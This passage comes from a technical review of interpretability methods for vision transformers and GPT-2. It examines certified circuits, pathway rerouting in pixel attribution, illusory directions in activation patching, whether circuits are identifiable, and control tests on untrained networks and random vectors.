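To see where the guarantee comes from, suppose somebody swaps one of the pictures for another. In a fraction $p$ of the runs, the procedure would have deleted that picture anyway, so the swap makes no difference. One change can therefore alter a component's share by at most $1 - p$, and $r$ changes can alter it by at most $1 - p^r$. A component that starts above $\tau$ keeps its majority as long as $\tau - (1 - p^r) \geq 0.5$, which gives

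$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5 - \tau)}{\log p} \right\rfloor$$

For images, Anani and colleagues use $p = 0.6$ and $\tau = 0.95$. A share of 0.95 can fall to 0.55 after one change and to 0.31 after two, so the guarantee covers only one change to a set of 50 pictures. But two of Vi-CD's samples, with 128 pictures each, could differ in most of their pictures.

In GPT-2, the guarantee covers up to 59 changes to a set of 100 prompts because $p$ is as high as 0.99. Each run then contains one prompt on average, so the procedure in effect identifies the edges that the search finds from almost any single prompt.

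The theorem also states that a certified component keeps its status after $r$ changes, but the proof shows only that most runs would still include it. If the share of runs that include it fell from 0.96 to 0.56, a new certification would abstain and the component would drop out of the circuit. The proof does rule out the component becoming certified as irrelevant.

In ResNet-101, a convolutional network, the best ordinary circuits kept 70% of the channels and correctly classified 83% of their class's pictures. Certified circuits kept 34% of the channels and correctly classified 95%, compared with 78% for the full model. In the "digital watch" circuit, the procedure kept channels that responded to watch faces and dropped channels that responded mostly to things like hands and wrists. Anani and colleagues conclude that unstable components tend to be spurious.

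The accuracy figures don't show that a circuit recognises its class, because every test picture belongs to that class. A circuit that output "digital watch" for every picture would score 100% on the digital watch test. Certified circuits scored 98% on ImageNet-O, whose objects come from outside ImageNet's thousand classes, so that score can't come from recognising the right object.

Anani and colleagues certified edges in a GPT-2 graph that includes the attention heads. They used only MLP output channels as components in ViT-B/16, so no attention head in a ViT appears to have a certificate yet. Certifying Vi-CD's edges would also take a lot of computation. Simpler searches can compute each picture's scores once and reuse them in all 1,000 runs, but Vi-CD removes edges in sequence, so it would have to start again for each run.

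A certificate also applies only to the search, not to the model. A search that returned the same three heads for any set of pictures would be certified for any number of changes to the set. If every zebra picture contained grass, deleting pictures at random would never expose the heads that respond to grass. Anani and colleagues warn against treating a certified circuit as a complete account of the model.

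### The right output by another route

In *Beyond Output Faithfulness*, Zhang and McMillan (2025) study a different failure they call pathway rerouting, in which an explanation reproduces the model's output through parts of the network that the model barely used on the original image. They examine maps of important pixels, but circuits could fail in the same way.

Insertion is a common test of maps that rank pixels by importance. It starts from a blank picture, restores the pixels in order of importance and averages the probability of the class along the way. Zhang and McMillan optimised this score directly, using gradients to adjust which pixels to keep. Their method scored 0.849 on ImageNet with ResNet50, a convolutional network, compared with 0.566 for the best standard method, but its maps consisted of scattered fragments.

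When applied to a completely black picture, the method got the network to predict the target class for 97.1% of the classes. The method sets which pixels stay black and which take a neutral replacement colour, so it can create a pattern that the network classifies as a zebra even though the picture contains no part of one.

A second check looked inside the network. For each picture, Zhang and McMillan switched off channels near the output, always choosing the most damaging one next, until the probability of the class had halved. They repeated the insertion test with those channels off and computed

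$$\rho = \frac{\text{insertion score with the channels off}}{\text{normal insertion score}}$$

A low $\rho$ means the restored pixels work through the channels that supported the original prediction. In ResNet50, $\rho$ was between 0.38 and 0.46 for the standard methods in the main comparison and 0.82 for the optimised maps. In a control on VGG16, another convolutional network, switching off the same number of random channels left the scores almost unchanged.

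To prevent rerouting, Zhang and McMillan blocked every optimisation step that would move an internal activation further from its value on the original picture. They tested both versions on DeiT-Small, a small ViT, switching off patch tokens in place of channels:

| Method | Insertion score | Cosine with original activations | $\rho$ for tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 0.518 | 0.861 | 0.467 |
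| SLOC, which aims for scores that add up to the output | 0.596 | 0.858 | 0.462 |
| Optimised, with blocking | 0.609 | 0.918 | 0.397 |
| Optimised, without blocking | 0.844 | 0.826 | 0.453 |

Starting from a black picture, the unblocked version produced 99.5% of the requested classes and the blocked version 0.1%. The other evidence for rerouting is weaker than in the convolutional networks. AttnLRP and SLOC both have a higher $\rho$ than the method that was supposed to fail, and Zhang and McMillan acknowledge that this check doesn't separate them. The blocked version's high cosine is partly a result of the blocking itself, which acts on the activations that the cosine compares. The case for rerouting in a ViT therefore rests largely on the black-picture test, which compares only the two optimised versions.

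For pixel maps, Zhang and McMillan seem to have found a loophole in the test rather than a fault in standard attribution methods, which don't optimise the insertion score and have a low $\rho$ in the convolutional networks. This defence is weaker for Vi-CD, which does select its edges by their effect on the output. But Vi-CD can only switch about 2,000 edges on or off, while a pixel mask sets a continuous value for each of 50,176 pixels, so Vi-CD has much less room to construct an artificial signal.

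Zhang and McMillan's second check would also work for circuits. One could find the heads whose removal most reduces the zebra logit in the intact model, then remove the same heads while running the zebra circuit. If the circuit still recognised zebras, it would be using a different route from the intact model.

### Activating a dormant direction

A single direction can mislead in a similar way. To patch along a unit vector $v$, one takes the activation $a$ from the current input and replaces only its component along $v$ with that of the activation $a'$ from another input:

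$$a_{\text{new}} = a + (v \cdot a' - v \cdot a)\,v$$

The output can change as though the concept had changed even when $v$ does not carry the concept. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows this with a network small enough to check every step. The network turns a number $x$ into three hidden numbers, $(x, 0, x)$, and outputs twice the second plus the third. The output is therefore $x$, and only the third number contributes to it. The first number is disconnected, because it varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second is dormant, because it could affect the output but is always zero.

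Patching from the input 5 into the input 1 along (0.71, 0.71, 0), a direction that ignores the third number, changes the hidden numbers from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, as if the direction had carried the input, but the difference between the two inputs came from the disconnected number, and the patch copied it into the dormant number.

Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2, on a task where the model must complete a sentence with the correct one of two names. They used optimisation to search for a direction that represents which name comes first. The percentages below measure how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the correct name. At 100% the model has no preference, and above 100% it prefers the wrong name.

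| What the patch replaces | Reduction in preference |
|---|---|
| All hidden activations of the MLP in layer 8 | −8% |
| One direction in those activations | 46.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% |
| The whole residual stream after layer 8 | 123.6% |
| One direction in the residual stream | 140.7% |

Makelov and colleagues found that replacing all of the MLP's activations slightly helped the model, but replacing only their component along one direction removed almost half of the model's preference. Most of that effect disappeared when they removed the disconnected part of the direction, even though that part had no effect by itself. They also tested the direction in the residual stream, and further experiments supported its role in the computation.

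These comparisons serve as controls. Checking that the patch is small would not work as a control, because patching along one direction never moves an activation further than replacing it completely does (*Whose Effect Is It?*, 2026). A larger effect than replacing the whole activation also does not prove that a direction is illusory, since the direction in the residual stream had a larger effect too.

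According to *Whose Effect Is It?*, Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied in 2024 that such effects can still be meaningful. The toy network gives this reply some support, because Makelov and colleagues show that rotating the axes of its hidden layer can make their illusory direction the one that passes on the input. Which direction is real therefore depends on the choice of axes. Makelov and colleagues respond that the axes are less arbitrary in a transformer, where such a rotation would have to mix MLP activations with the residual stream.

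ViT-B's MLPs have the same dimensions as GPT-2's. Each expands a token to 3,072 numbers and then reduces it to 768, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden layer have no effect on the MLP's output. Patching a concept in that layer therefore carries the same risk. Patching heads should be safer, because $W_O$ maps 64 numbers to 768 and normally loses no information.

The choice of concept vector matters too. In the earlier toy layer, the classifier's CAV was (0.71, −0.71), although the second number had the same average with and without stripes. Patching along this CAV from the striped picture (3, 1) into the plain picture (1, 1) gives (2, 0), whose second number occurs in none of the four pictures' activations. Patching along the difference in means gives (3, 1), the activation of the striped picture. A difference in means has almost no component along directions that the concept leaves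 unchanged, so it can hardly activate a dormant direction. Żukowska and colleagues steer with differences in means, which counts in their favour.

They also claim that the predictable effects of steering confirm that their circuits capture genuine mechanisms. Research on editing facts in language models gives reason for caution. Hase and colleagues found that one can successfully edit a fact in weights that don't seem to store it. Makelov and colleagues cite this finding and explain that the edit may work through a dormant pathway. A successful edit therefore shows that the edited weights can influence the output, but not that the model normally uses them to do so. The random-edge controls partly address this concern, because steering elsewhere worked less well.

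### Is there a single circuit to find?

The toy network also illustrates a more general problem. A circuit is identifiable if the available evidence rules out every alternative. Patching along a unit vector $d = (d_1, d_2, d_3)$ reproduces the other input's output exactly whenever

$$(d_1 + d_3)(2d_2 + d_3) = 1$$

The first factor is how much the direction picks up per unit of input, and the second is how strongly it affects the output. The true direction (0, 0, 1) satisfies the equation, but so do (0.71, 0.71, 0), (0.71, 0, 0.71), (0, 0.89, 0.45) and infinitely many others. No number of inputs would separate them, because the equation doesn't contain the input.

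For heads and edges, the standard tests of faithfulness and completeness can narrow the choice of circuit. Suppose a model recognises zebras if either edge A or edge B is intact. A alone, B alone and both together are all faithful circuits, but only both together are complete, since the model can still use B when A is removed. If the model needs both edges, only both together are faithful. Requiring faithfulness and completeness therefore selects both edges in either case, and one has to cut them separately to learn whether they are alternatives. Vi-CD tests only faithfulness, which leaves the choice between A and B open. This argument holds only while the kind of ablation is fixed, since changing it can change which components the task requires.

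Other researchers treat the problem as statistical. Anani and colleagues cite work by Méloux and colleagues in which paraphrasing the prompts markedly changed the circuits that EAP-IG found in a language model. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) computes confidence intervals for causal claims about circuits and shows, in small image models and GPT-2, when apparent differences between methods lack statistical support. But even when the confidence interval for a circuit's faithfulness is narrow, another circuit may be just as faithful.

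*Provable Guarantees for Automated Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* uses formal verification to find circuits that agree with the model over a whole continuous region of inputs. According to Anani and colleagues, exact verification of this kind works only for small models and simple datasets, such as handwritten digits. This method, too, can confirm two different circuits for the same behaviour.

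### Untrained models and meaningless vectors

One can also test a method where there is nothing to find, such as on an untrained network. Makelov and colleagues cite Adebayo and colleagues (2018), who found that some popular methods for highlighting pixels gave similar results whether or not the network had been trained. A map from such a method may outline a zebra because of its strong edges, whatever the network has learned.

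Zhang and McMillan applied this check to a version of their method that uses blocking. They replaced VGG16's weights with random ones layer by layer, starting at the output. In their sea lion example, the animal's shape faded first and simple edges lasted longer, so the map depended on what the network had learned. They show this only for a convolutional network.

The main studies of ViT heads don't appear to test their methods on an untrained model, and the results would probably differ between methods. In an untrained ViT, attention should be close to uniform, so every head would give the text in a picture about the same share of attention and Dyslexify's outliers should disappear. SAMD would still return three heads, and reversing them would still tend to lower the class logit, so the test would have to compare the size of the scores and effects with those in the trained model.

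A meaningless target would test Vi-CD better than an untrained model would, because Vi-CD needs pictures that the model classifies correctly. In CLIP, one could replace the text embedding for "zebra" with a random vector and search for the edges that preserve the image's dot product with that vector. If the resulting circuits were as small as the zebra circuits and recovered as large a share of the effect, sparsity would be weak evidence that a circuit is specific to zebras.

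Gandelsman and colleagues make one check of this kind when they compare ChatGPT's descriptions with random vectors. Liu and colleagues also use random directions, but their method uses them to find the heads that read text, so they don't serve as a check.

A method that passes such a check depends on the trained weights, but it can still select the wrong heads. These checks are therefore mainly useful for ruling methods out.

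The table lists controls for the main methods in ViTs. It has no columns for rerouting or untrained models because none of these methods appears to have a published result for either.

| Method | Same number of random components | New example pictures | Meaningless vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| T-TCAV | Does not select components | Mixed: scores varied considerably over 50 negative sets | None found, only a t-test against 0.5 |
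| SAMD | None found for ViTs | Not analysed, as Su and colleagues acknowledge | None found |
| TEXTSPAN | Passed: location heads beat the best of five random draws in three models | None found | Passed: descriptions beat random vectors |
| RepDecompose | None found | None found | None found |
| Dyslexify | None found | Selection of heads not retested, but the benefit carried over to real photographs | Does not use a concept vector |
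| Vi-CD | Passed in steering, though random edges produced part of the effect | Mixed: similarity of 0.6 to 0.8, with most edges from heads to later layers unstable | None found |
| Residual replacement model | Passed when keeping only the circuit, weak when removing it | None found | None found |
| Cross-layer transcoders | Passed, with an unexplained rise in accuracy for random features in CLIP | None found | None found |
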